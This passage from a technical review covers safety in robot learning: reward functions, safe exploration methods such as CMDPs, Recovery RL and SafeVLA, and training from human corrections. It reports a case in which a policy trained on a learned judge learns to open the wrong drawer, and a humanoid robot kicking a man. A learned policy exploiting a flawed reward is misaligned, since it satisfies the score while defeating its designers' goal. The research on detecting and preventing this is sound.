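Developers often check that a judge scores successes higher than failures and that the robot's success rate rises during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found that a policy can pass both checks while learning to act on the wrong object. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from a learned judge called Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the share of wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

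The researchers then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Reward used in training | Correct drawer opened | Failed and opened wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other drawers reset | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all of the starting policy's runs was only 0.32, because most failures made little progress, so opening the wrong drawer scored much higher than a typical attempt.

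A standard formula shows the effect when training also penalises the policy for straying from its starting behaviour. If every run with outcome $c$ gets the same score $r_c$, the outcome's share of runs changes from $p_0(c)$ to

$$p(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,e^{r_c/\eta}}{\sum_k p_0(k)\,e^{r_k/\eta}},$$

where the sum covers all outcomes and a smaller $\eta$ lets the policy change more. The starting policy succeeded in 17% of runs, opened the wrong drawer in 14%, and failed in other ways in 69%. The average scores imply about 0.18 for those other failures. With $\eta = 0.5$, successes rise to about 30% of runs and wrong-drawer failures to about 23%. Both outcomes replace low-scoring failures.

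The usual accuracy check missed the problem for the same reason. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54%.

Luo and colleagues propose checking how the reward scores wrong-object failures before training. If these failures outscore the runs they could replace, the reward is likely to make them more common. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. However, someone must think of the relevant failure in advance, and the studies cover only drawers and stacking.

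They also fixed the reward by redrawing each simulated scene with the other drawers back in their original positions, so that opening the wrong one earned no credit. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved, did not work on the drawer task because successful runs also nudged the other drawers slightly and lost their reward.

### How large a penalty for touching a person

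A designer can subtract a penalty for unwanted contact instead of cancelling the whole reward, but then has to decide how large the penalty should be. Suppose a robot has a careful route that never touches anyone and completes the task in 80% of runs. A shorter route brushes past a person, which raises success to 95% but causes contact in 10% of runs. If a completed task earns 1 and each contact costs $w$, the average rewards are

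$$J_{\text{careful}} = 0.80, \qquad J_{\text{short}} = 0.95 - 0.10\,w.$$

The short route scores higher whenever the penalty $w$ is less than 1.5 task rewards. With a penalty equal to one task reward, which a designer might think severe, training would still favour the route with contact, by 0.85 to 0.80.

This threshold depends on numbers the designer may not know in advance. If the robot's sensors detect only half of the contacts, the penalty has to exceed 3. If the short route causes contact in only 1% of runs, the penalty has to exceed 15, because the robot gains the same extra success with a tenth of the contacts. A single value of $w$ also penalizes brushing someone's sleeve as much as hitting them in the face.

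A very large penalty for contact can make the robot useless. If even the careful route causes contact in 1% of runs, a penalty of 100 brings its average reward down to −0.20. Standing still earns 0, so training favours it. An alternative is to limit expected harm and maximise the task reward within that limit.

### The Unitree G1 that kicked a man after falling

The humanoid robot that hit a man in the nose in February 2026 may have been trained with a reward that didn't account for people. Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a Unitree G1 losing its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to grab it before it fell. As it hit the ground, the robot thrashed its limbs and struck him. The video later shows him squatting with a bleeding nose.

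Eren Chen, who shared the video, wrote that Unitree's reinforcement learning trains the robot to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". He says he works for Booster Robotics, another humanoid maker. Landymore finds Chen's explanation plausible because other videos show fallen G1 robots thrashing, though not every time. Neither Landymore nor the Vietnamese news site Kenh14 reports an explanation from Unitree.

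A simple reward for getting up might increase with the height and uprightness of the robot's torso and decrease slightly with wasted effort. Without a term for hitting people, kicking someone would incur no extra penalty. If Unitree used such a reward, the policy acted as the reward specified, and the fault lay in the term the designers left out.

The video also fits other explanations. The robot may still have been trying to regain its balance when it kicked, or the man's attempt to grab it may have put it in a situation its training did not cover. Unitree's training code and the robot's logs could help settle the question, but Chen's post relies on the video. Even if he is right, a penalty for hitting people would help only if training included people close to a falling robot.

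## Exploring safely while learning on a real robot

A robot that learns a physical task by trial and error can cause harm before it has learned the task. For example, a robot learning to fall safely near people will first fall badly near them. Researchers call the problem of limiting this harm safe exploration.

### Why learning involves risk

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the results of different actions, so a robot must sometimes try an action whose result it can't yet predict. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. The robot has to try new grips to find a better one, but if it tips the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before learning can continue.

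Risky attempts add up quickly. A robot that chooses 10 actions a second and varies 1% of them at random tries 360 variations an hour. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, calls large-scale random exploration on physical robots generally impractical because of slow interactions, costly resets, equipment wear and safety risks.

Imitation learning avoids deliberate experiments, but the robot can still drift into situations that nobody demonstrated. The demonstrations also contain few harmful actions, so the policy has little evidence about what to avoid. However, imitation is a good starting point for reinforcement learning. A robot that can already grasp a carton needs to explore only small changes to its grip, which is much safer than starting with random movements.

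### A limit on expected harm

Choosing a penalty for contact is difficult, as the example of the careful and short routes showed. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) uses a limit instead. The designer supplies a reward $r$ for the task, a separate cost $c$ for harm, and a limit $b$ on the expected total cost:

$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le b.$$

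Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $J_c$ is its expected total cost. The cost is often 1 for a harmful step and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, gives later steps slightly less weight. A designer can also set several costs, each with its own limit.

The Lagrangian method solves this problem by turning the limit back into a penalty, but one whose size $\lambda$ changes during training:

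$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[-J_r(\theta) + \lambda\,(J_c(\theta) - b)\big], \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\theta_k) - b)\big).$$

After each round $k$, the penalty rises if the policy's cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the penalty changes.

In the earlier example, the short route caused contact in 10% of runs and the careful route in none, but the careful route scored higher only when the penalty exceeded 1.5. Suppose the limit is 0.01 contacts per run, the penalty $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 1, and the policy always takes whichever route currently scores higher. The policy takes the short route for 17 rounds, while $\lambda$ rises by 0.09 a round to 1.53. It then switches to the careful route, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.01 a round until the short route scores higher again. Training therefore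 brings $\lambda$ to about 1.5 without the designer having to calculate that value.

In the long run, this policy takes the short route in about one round in ten, so it averages exactly 0.01 contacts per run. Training uses the whole allowance because the short route succeeds more often.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed making constraints the standard approach to safe exploration, partly because the right penalty is hard to choose in advance. A constraint kept separate from the reward is also easier to reuse. A rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another.

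Critics object that a designer who forgets a hazard when writing the reward function can also forget it when writing the cost function, so constraints only move the alignment problem from one to the other. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions. This helps with hazards that are easier to recognise than to define, but a learned cost function can contain the same kinds of error as a learned reward function.

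### What an average allows

Under a limit of 0.01 harmful contacts per episode, 1,000 robots that each clear ten tables a day (10,000 episodes) could harm people 100 times a day. A limit of 0.0001 would allow one harmful contact a day across the fleet, but a single robot would need about 10,000 episodes to experience one, so it would have very little data to learn from.

An average also hides how harm is distributed. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, point out that an average treats rare severe harm and frequent mild harm as equal. Suppose a light touch counts as 1 and a serious injury as 100. Over 10,000 episodes, one policy causes 100 light touches and another causes one serious injury. Both average 0.01 per episode. If every contact counts as 1, the policy that injures someone looks 100 times safer.

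One alternative is to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a chosen percentage of episodes with the highest costs. Over the worst 0.1%, or 10 episodes in this example, the policy with light touches averages 1 and the policy with the injury averages 10. Developers can also limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold, or set a separate limit for each state. But to estimate the worst outcomes accurately, they need data on rare, severe events, which they most want to avoid on a physical robot.

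Eckel and colleagues propose measuring the longest unbroken series of harmful steps as a share of the episode. This measure distinguishes a robot that presses on someone's hand for eight steps from one that taps it eight times. They tested five algorithms in a simple two-dimensional world with four levels of difficulty. On the two hardest levels, no algorithm learned to stay safely in the corridor that contained the best permitted position.

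### A safe final policy and safe training

A policy can cause a lot of harm during training even if it meets its limit by the end. In the two-route example, the robot took the short route for 17 rounds before switching. With 100 runs per round, it would have touched people about 170 times.

Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, the average cost over all of training, as well as the cost of the final policy. They released a set of simulated tasks for measuring both. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the release, called for algorithms that are safe even while learning, so that a self-driving car, for example, could learn to avoid accidents without having any.

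Standard constrained methods don't stay within their limits throughout training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that two well-known methods repeatedly broke their limits on Safety Gym tasks, especially early in training, and continued to do so even after their policies had stopped improving.

### How SafeVLA trains a safer policy

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied a CMDP to VLA models. Their method has four steps.

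**Modelling hazards.** The researchers set three household tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one, which combines the other two. They then wrote rules to detect five hazards:

- getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in a tight corner
- hitting something that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- damaging fragile items near the target
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
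- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Some rules check a single step, and others check a sequence of steps. For the second hazard, the software keeps a list of objects the robot has seen recently and records a violation if the robot hits a listed object that is not in the current image. Each violation counts as 1. None of the five hazards involves contact with a person.

**Eliciting unsafe behaviour.** A policy can't learn to avoid hazards that never appear in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore used 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 object models, and made sure hazards occurred often. When they applied the same training method in simple one-room scenes without these hazards, the policy averaged 5.0 violations per episode instead of 1.9, and its success rate was 64.5% instead of 86.5%.

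The researchers started with SPOC, a model trained by imitation in simulation, and trained it further with the Lagrangian method. They limited safety violations to a fifth of the level that FLaRe, a method that rewards only task success, had reached by the end of its training. For finding objects, the limit was about 2.3 violations per episode. Training took 15 million steps for finding or picking up objects and 25 million for fetching, but violations usually fell below the limit within about a million steps. Adjusting the penalty for violations during training also led to more successes than any fixed penalty that met the same limit.

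**Evaluation.** Zhang and colleagues compared the result with SPOC, FLaRe and a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty for violations. Each cell shows the success rate, followed by the average number of violations per episode:

| Method | Finding | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 43.0%; 13.5 | 86.0%; 10.3 | 14.0%; 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%; 12.4 | 91.2%; 7.1 | 60.5%; 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0%; 4.8 | 91.8%; 7.5 | 45.0%; 18.2 |
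| SafeVLA | 86.5%; 1.9 | 92.8%; 0.4 | 63.7%; 8.1 |

Across the three tasks combined, SafeVLA had 83.58% fewer violations than FLaRe and succeeded slightly more often. The fixed penalty reduced violations on two of the tasks but also substantially reduced successes. SafeVLA's eight violations per fetching task would still be far too many in a home, although many could be minor bumps. Another table in the paper gives 9.0 for the same test.

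SafeVLA also committed fewer violations than FLaRe on tasks with unfamiliar goals and instructions that no policy could complete. SafeVLA averaged 2.2 violations per episode, while FLaRe averaged 71.7, partly because FLaRe kept colliding with things. This matters in homes, where a robot will sometimes receive a request it can't carry out.

The evidence that SafeVLA generalises to new hazards is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested it on five additional types of violation that GPT-4 suggested, such as hitting walls and making objects fall. SafeVLA averaged 0.5 of these per episode, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. But the original rules already covered 95% to 100% of the violations of each new type, so the test mostly counted the same incidents again.

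All of SafeVLA's exploration took place in simulation, so its mistakes couldn't hurt anyone. If a physical robot took ten steps a second, the first million steps would take about 28 hours, and 15 million would take more than 17 days without a break. The simulator also detected every collision automatically, whereas a physical robot's sensors might miss some. The researchers tested the trained policy on one pick-up task with a physical two-armed robot. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success or collision rates.

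Hu and colleagues, who built the AEGIS runtime filter, object that retraining needs a lot of computing power and makes safety a soft objective instead of a firm rule. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) make the related criticism that penalties on expected cost tend to leave some violations or make the policy too cautious. Their method estimates from which states the robot can still stay safe. In those states, training maximises the task reward, and near unsafe states it teaches the robot to recover. Across five benchmarks, they report 57% lower safety costs on average and a success rate 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. But their safety scores come from a vision-language model, so the method may not teach a policy to avoid hazards that the model misses.

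### Restricting what the robot can try

Some methods reduce harm during learning by restricting exploration or moving it away from the physical robot. *SafeDojo* (2026), for example, trains a VLA model inside a learned world model, which predicts future video frames and the risk of collision. The VLA model can make mistakes there without causing physical harm, but the quality of its training depends on how accurate the predictions are.

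Recovery RL, the method that Thananjeyan and colleagues developed, lets a robot explore in the physical world with two policies. The task policy tries to do the job, and the recovery policy takes over when danger is near. A safety critic, a network that estimates future harm, decides between them:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{t}\, c_t \,\middle|\, s, a\right].$$

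Here $c_t$ is 1 if the robot breaks a safety rule at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the first violation. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 1, the result is the probability that the robot will break a rule after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When this estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. If the threshold is 10%, a pull on the milk carton with an estimated 30% chance of tipping it would trigger the recovery policy. Unlike the reset policies described earlier, which have to return to the start, a recovery policy only has to reach a nearby safe state.

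The critic needs examples of violations before the robot starts exploring. In the obstacle tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered towards the nearest obstacle. For the task of pulling one block out from among others, they guided the gripper towards that block and added random movements that made toppling likely. About 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results on that task. Both the critic and the recovery policy continued to learn during exploration.

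The task policy also needs to learn from the recovery policy's interventions. If the system recorded only the recovery action, the task policy might keep proposing the same dangerous move. The researchers therefore paired each proposed action with what happened after the recovery policy took over. Without this step, the robot rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during training. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method. They also tested it on a physical surgical research robot, which had to move its instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The ratio there was three times better, though they did only three runs of each algorithm.

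In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot failed to escape it. The method also needs examples of violations, which makes it hard to use for preventing injuries, since nobody can ethically record a robot hitting people to train a critic. The examples could come from a mannequin or simulator instead, but the critic might then not account correctly for how real people move.

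Shielding blocks actions that could break a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the designer writes rules about sequences of events, such as never releasing a glass until it is resting on a surface. Software combines the rules with a simplified model of the surroundings to work out which actions to block. Control barrier functions serve a similar purpose for rules about distance. Shielding doesn't depend on how the policy works, and it improved learning in most of the paper's experiments. Its main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

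Another approach starts with a policy known to be safe and allows only changes that the robot can confidently predict will also be safe. *ActSafe* (2024) reports that this makes learning much harder, because the robot can't explore freely. For example, it might never discover a better way to hold a pan if learning it requires trying a grip that it can't first show to be safe.

Soft or force-limited hardware reduces the harm from a bad action without anyone having to predict which actions are bad. Slowing the arm also helps, because its kinetic energy depends on the square of its speed. An arm with a moving mass of 4 kg carries 2 joules at 1 m/s but only 0.125 joules at 0.25 m/s. Padding spreads the force of an impact, but none of these measures gives much protection if the robot is holding a carving knife.

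| Approach | What developers need before learning starts |
|---|---|
| CMDP with the Lagrangian method | A cost for each relevant harm and a limit |
| Safety critic with a recovery policy | Examples of violations |
| Shielding | Safety rules and an approximate model of when actions break them |
| Safe starting policy | A policy known to be safe and reliable predictions about small changes |
| Soft or force-limited hardware | The forces people can tolerate and the objects the robot will hold |

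The Lagrangian method needs the least advance knowledge of how harm occurs, but the robot learns this by causing harm. The method therefore suits simulation but is a poor choice as the only safeguard on a physical robot. For a robot learning near people, limiting speed and force is the most dependable starting point, because it doesn't require the robot to recognise danger. A recovery policy or shield can then protect against some of the remaining hazards.

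### Recent learning on physical robots

*Mulligan* (2026) compares QT-Opt, an early system that needed months of robot time across a fleet to learn grasping, with newer methods that need only minutes on one robot. But the newer methods start each attempt from a narrow range of positions, so the comparison doesn't show that robots now learn general skills in minutes.

Researchers usually protect a robot during learning by limiting its movements and having a person watch. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a robot learned eight tasks with limits on where its gripper could move but not on how it could rotate, and an operator could take control. In *OHP-RL* (2026), an arm learned three tasks, including pressing a bell, while an operator corrected it whenever it moved towards an unsafe position.

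Constant human supervision is expensive and tiring. Liu et al. (2026) say it keeps exploration safe but limits how long and how widely robots can train, and they propose a method that needs no human supervisor in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. In *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) replaced the supervisor with an AI agent that suggests corrections and marks areas the robot should not explore. The robot learned three tasks with less practice than methods that use human corrections, but this doesn't show that the agent would notice a hand near the gripper as reliably as a person would.

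Larger projects train a shared policy on many robots at once. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 16 two-armed robots, with people intervening when necessary. The robots learned eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and reached an average success rate of 95%.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used a larger fleet of 96 robots running a policy based on π0. Operators reset the scene and labelled each attempt a success or failure. The system then searched successful attempts for moments that resembled the lead-up to a failure, and trained the policy to imitate what the successful robots had done. This is closer to imitation than to standard reinforcement learning, but the robots still learned from their own attempts. Success on a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

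On average, a fault interrupted some part of the fleet every 22 minutes, or about once every 35 hours per robot if all 96 ran continuously. These figures count interruptions, so they are a poor measure of danger to people. The labels can also miss danger. If a robot packs a phone correctly but swings its arm too close to someone, the whole fleet may learn to copy the movement unless the operators label the attempt a failure.

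The people involved in these experiments were mainly operators, who supervised the robots, reset scenes or labelled results. Bystanders, such as a restaurant guest or a toddler, might not know that a robot is learning or how to stop it. These experiments are too few to show how often robots learn near bystanders, and their success rates don't measure the risk to bystanders. That risk will matter more if companies let robots keep learning after deployment, as both fleet projects propose. Simulation may not fully replace learning on real robots, since Ray and colleagues expected interactions with people to be among the hardest things to simulate.

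## Learning from human interventions and corrections

Operators who supervise a learning robot can intervene by taking over or correcting it while it acts. An intervention can prevent an accident, and it also shows what to do in a situation that the robot's own actions led to. Developers can use recordings of interventions as training data. The evidence that interventions help robots learn is much stronger than the evidence that they improve safety.

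### How small imitation errors compound

A policy trained by behaviour cloning becomes less reliable once it drifts into situations its demonstrators never reached. Li and colleagues count this among the main safety problems of VLA models, because one perception failure can affect a whole sequence of actions.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert reaches, then

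$$J(\pi_{\text{BC}}) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2.$$

The policy's cost can exceed the expert's by at most $\epsilon T^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this limit is 100. A 100-step task can't cost more than 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the policy copies the expert 99% of the time.

The square appears because a longer task gives the robot more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps that each mistake can affect. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and gets every step wrong after its first error. Over 100 steps, it makes at least one error in 63% of runs and gets about 37 steps wrong on average. If it recovered from each error immediately, it would average one wrong step.

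DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the method Ross and colleagues introduced, can reduce the extra cost to roughly $\epsilon T$:

$$J(\pi_{\text{DAgger}}) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\epsilon T + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the learning policies reach, and this rate may be harder to keep low. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and the $O(1)$ term doesn't grow with $T$. If the expert can quickly recover from any mistake, $u$ is close to 1 and the main term is about 1 instead of 100.

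This condition often fails for physical robots. If the policy drops a glass at the start of a task that requires it, even an expert can't recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$. The bound then returns to $\epsilon T^2$, so DAgger offers the least protection against mistakes that can't be undone.

### The DAgger loop

DAgger collects training data in the situations where the policy needs it:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
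2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The expert can also control some of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition, all tasks where mistakes are harmless.

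Running a half-trained policy on a physical robot is dangerous. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) adds that experts choose worse actions when they can't feel the effect of what they do. If control keeps switching between the expert and the policy, the expert may experience this as a delay in the controls and start to overcorrect.

### Letting the person or the robot decide

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy acts until a human expert judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The expert then takes full control, steers the robot back to safety and returns control to the policy. HG-DAgger adds only these recovery movements to the training data.

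Kelly and colleagues used this method, HG-DAgger, to teach a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the policy trained by behavioral cloning collided once and left the road six times. The researchers caution that they collected too little driving data for strong statistical conclusions.

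They also used the interventions to estimate when the policy was unreliable. The policy consisted of several networks, and they measured its uncertainty by how much the networks' outputs differed. They considered the policy unreliable above a threshold, which they set to the average uncertainty at the moment of takeover over the last quarter of interventions. In simulation, collisions were 12 times as frequent when the car started above this threshold as when it started below it. However, the threshold could be too high if the expert habitually takes over late.

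Human gating requires someone to watch constantly. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, had the robot ask for help instead, within a budget set by the supervisor. The robot asks when a situation is unfamiliar, which it also measures by disagreement between networks, or when the policy is likely to fail:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q_{\mathcal{G}}(s,a).$$

The function $Q_{\mathcal{G}}(s,a)$ estimates the chance of reaching the goal after action $a$ in state $s$, with a discount for taking longer. This estimate helps the robot request intervention at familiar but delicate moments, such as when fitting a ring over a peg.

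With a budget of 1%, the robot asks for help when either the unfamiliarity of its current state or the estimated risk is higher than in 99% of the states it has visited. In simulation, it asked because of unfamiliarity in 1.15% of steps and because of risk in 0.79%, for a total of nearly 2%. The person keeps control until the policy would act much as they do and the estimated risk falls below its median.

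These are the success rates after training, with no help available:

| Method | Ring over a peg (simulation) | Cable around pegs (physical robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 of 100 | 0 of 15 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 10 of 15 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 12 of 15 |

Both HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger succeeded in every run when people could still intervene. In simulated training, though, people performed about twice as many actions per episode with ThriftyDAgger as with HG-DAgger, so some of ThriftyDAgger's advantage may come from having more human data.

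ThriftyDAgger defines risk only as failure at the task, so it may assign a low risk to a movement that reaches past someone's face to put a cup in the right place. The robot may also fail to ask for help when its networks all predict the same wrong action, which can happen because they learned from similar demonstrations.

### HIL-SERL: corrections in reinforcement learning

The DAgger methods imitate the supervisor, so they cannot improve on the supervisor's technique. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combined corrections with a reward. In its system, HIL-SERL, an operator first steers the robot through examples of success and failure. These examples train a classifier that gives a reward only when the task is complete. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

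Next, the robot practises while the operator watches, ready to take over with a 3D mouse if the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it can't leave. The system stores demonstrations and corrections in one dataset and everything that happens during practice in another. Each round of learning draws equally on both, so human actions strongly influence the result even though there are few of them. For tasks that involve contact, a low-level controller limits the arm's commands to keep exploration safe.

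Luo and colleagues tested each policy 100 times on each of these tasks:

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

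HIL-SERL took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train on each task except the timing belt. Imitation's success rate averaged 49.7% across all tasks. For most tasks, the imitation policy was HG-DAgger with the same number of practice episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of interventions, so the comparison is fair. HIL-SERL also completed tasks faster, in an average of 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6 for imitation.

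To check whether the corrections mattered, the researchers replaced them with 200 demonstrations. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan.

HIL-SERL did not use live corrections for the Jenga task because they would have been impractical with a fast-moving whip. Corrections therefore seem more useful for slow, precise work than for fast movements, which can also leave bystanders less time to move away. HIL-SERL also trained a separate, small policy for each task, so these results don't show that the method works for a VLA model.

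### RECAP: corrections for a VLA model

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe RECAP, the method behind Physical Intelligence's laundry and espresso results mentioned earlier.

The method starts by training a value function, a separate network that predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt incurs a large extra cost. The value function then helps estimate the advantage of an action, meaning how much better or worse things went than expected:

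$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $V$ is the predicted total of future rewards. Suppose the network predicts that making an espresso will take another 100 steps, so $V = -100$. If it predicts 40 more steps after the robot has taken 50, the advantage is $-50 - 40 + 100 = 10$, because the robot is 10 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot fumbles the cup and the network instead predicts 90 more steps, the advantage is $-40$.

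RECAP labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, and gives this label to the VLA model as text. The model trains on all the data, including the mistakes, and learns which actions go with each label. When the robot is running, the system supplies the positive label so that the model produces actions like those labeled positive in training.

RECAP labels every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always make good corrections, but they warn that taking over is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. If a startled operator knocked over a cup while correcting the arm, RECAP would still label that movement as positive.

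For box assembly, each of two rounds of training used 600 attempts without intervention and 360 in which an expert could step in. If each attempt lasted ten minutes, the time limit in testing, one round would take 160 hours of robot time. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but reached twice the original level after the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes with a success rate of about 90% at each stage.

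These results don't show how much the corrections contributed. When the researchers trained the robot to fold T-shirts and shorts without any corrections, its output rose by 50% in two rounds of 300 attempts. In another test without corrections, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded in 97% of trials, starting from a position in which it had often failed. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone, and practice as a way to improve speed and finer details.

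### Newer correction methods

*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes other methods that adapt VLA models with human help. HAPO uses interventions to steer the models away from unsatisfactory movements. ConRFT combines behaviour cloning with learned estimates of how well actions will turn out, which reduces the practice needed. The paper objects that such methods don't explicitly address changes in what the cameras see. A correction recorded on a tidy workbench may therefore not help in a cluttered kitchen.

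*ReF-HIL* (2026) is designed to learn more from each correction by shaping the robot's estimates of success around actions close to those the person chose. Tests on a physical arm measured how often the robot succeeded without help and how much human intervention it needed across five tasks, including precision assembly and handling soft objects. Fewer interventions reduce the human work involved in training, but they don't necessarily mean the robot is safer.

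### When a push on the arm is a correction

When a person pushes a robot's arm, many controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path. In 2017, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Rice University published a method that instead treats the push as evidence about the person's goal.

The method assumes that the reward for a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features, $R_\theta(\xi) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. The features $\Phi$ might include the path's distance from a laptop, and the weights $\theta$ represent how much the person cares about each one. If the robot planned path $\xi_R$ and the push changed it to $\xi_H$, Bayes' rule gives

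$$P(\theta \mid \xi_H, \xi_R) \propto P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

$P(\theta)$ is the robot's belief about the weights before the push. The other factor on the right is the probability that someone with those weights would make this correction. It is high when a small effort produces a large improvement by that person's standards. With some simplifying assumptions, the robot can update its estimate directly:

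$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much one push counts.

Suppose the robot is carrying a full cup past a laptop, and someone pushes the arm 20 centimetres farther away. The push also accidentally lifts the cup 10 centimetres. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 per centimetre, the weight on distance from the laptop rises by 1 and the weight on height rises by 0.5. The robot learns to avoid laptops, as the person wanted, but it also learns to carry cups higher, so a dropped cup will fall farther. A later version of the method reduces this problem by updating the weight of only one feature for each push.

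The robot can also misread a push when its features don't include the person's reason for pushing. If someone pushed the arm because it was approaching their face, a robot with no feature for faces might conclude that the person was worried about the laptop. The next time it cleared the table, it could keep well away from the laptop and come just as close to someone's face. An accidental bump can cause similar errors, because a force sensor measures how hard someone pushed but not why.

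A standard VLA model can't apply this update directly because it has no explicit list of features and weights. Developers could record the corrected path as a demonstration, but the recording wouldn't show why the person changed it.

### What supervisors miss

Interventions often come too late to prevent harm, because a surprised person may need a second or more to respond. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger. A late correction can still teach the robot how to recover, even if it doesn't prevent harm at the time.

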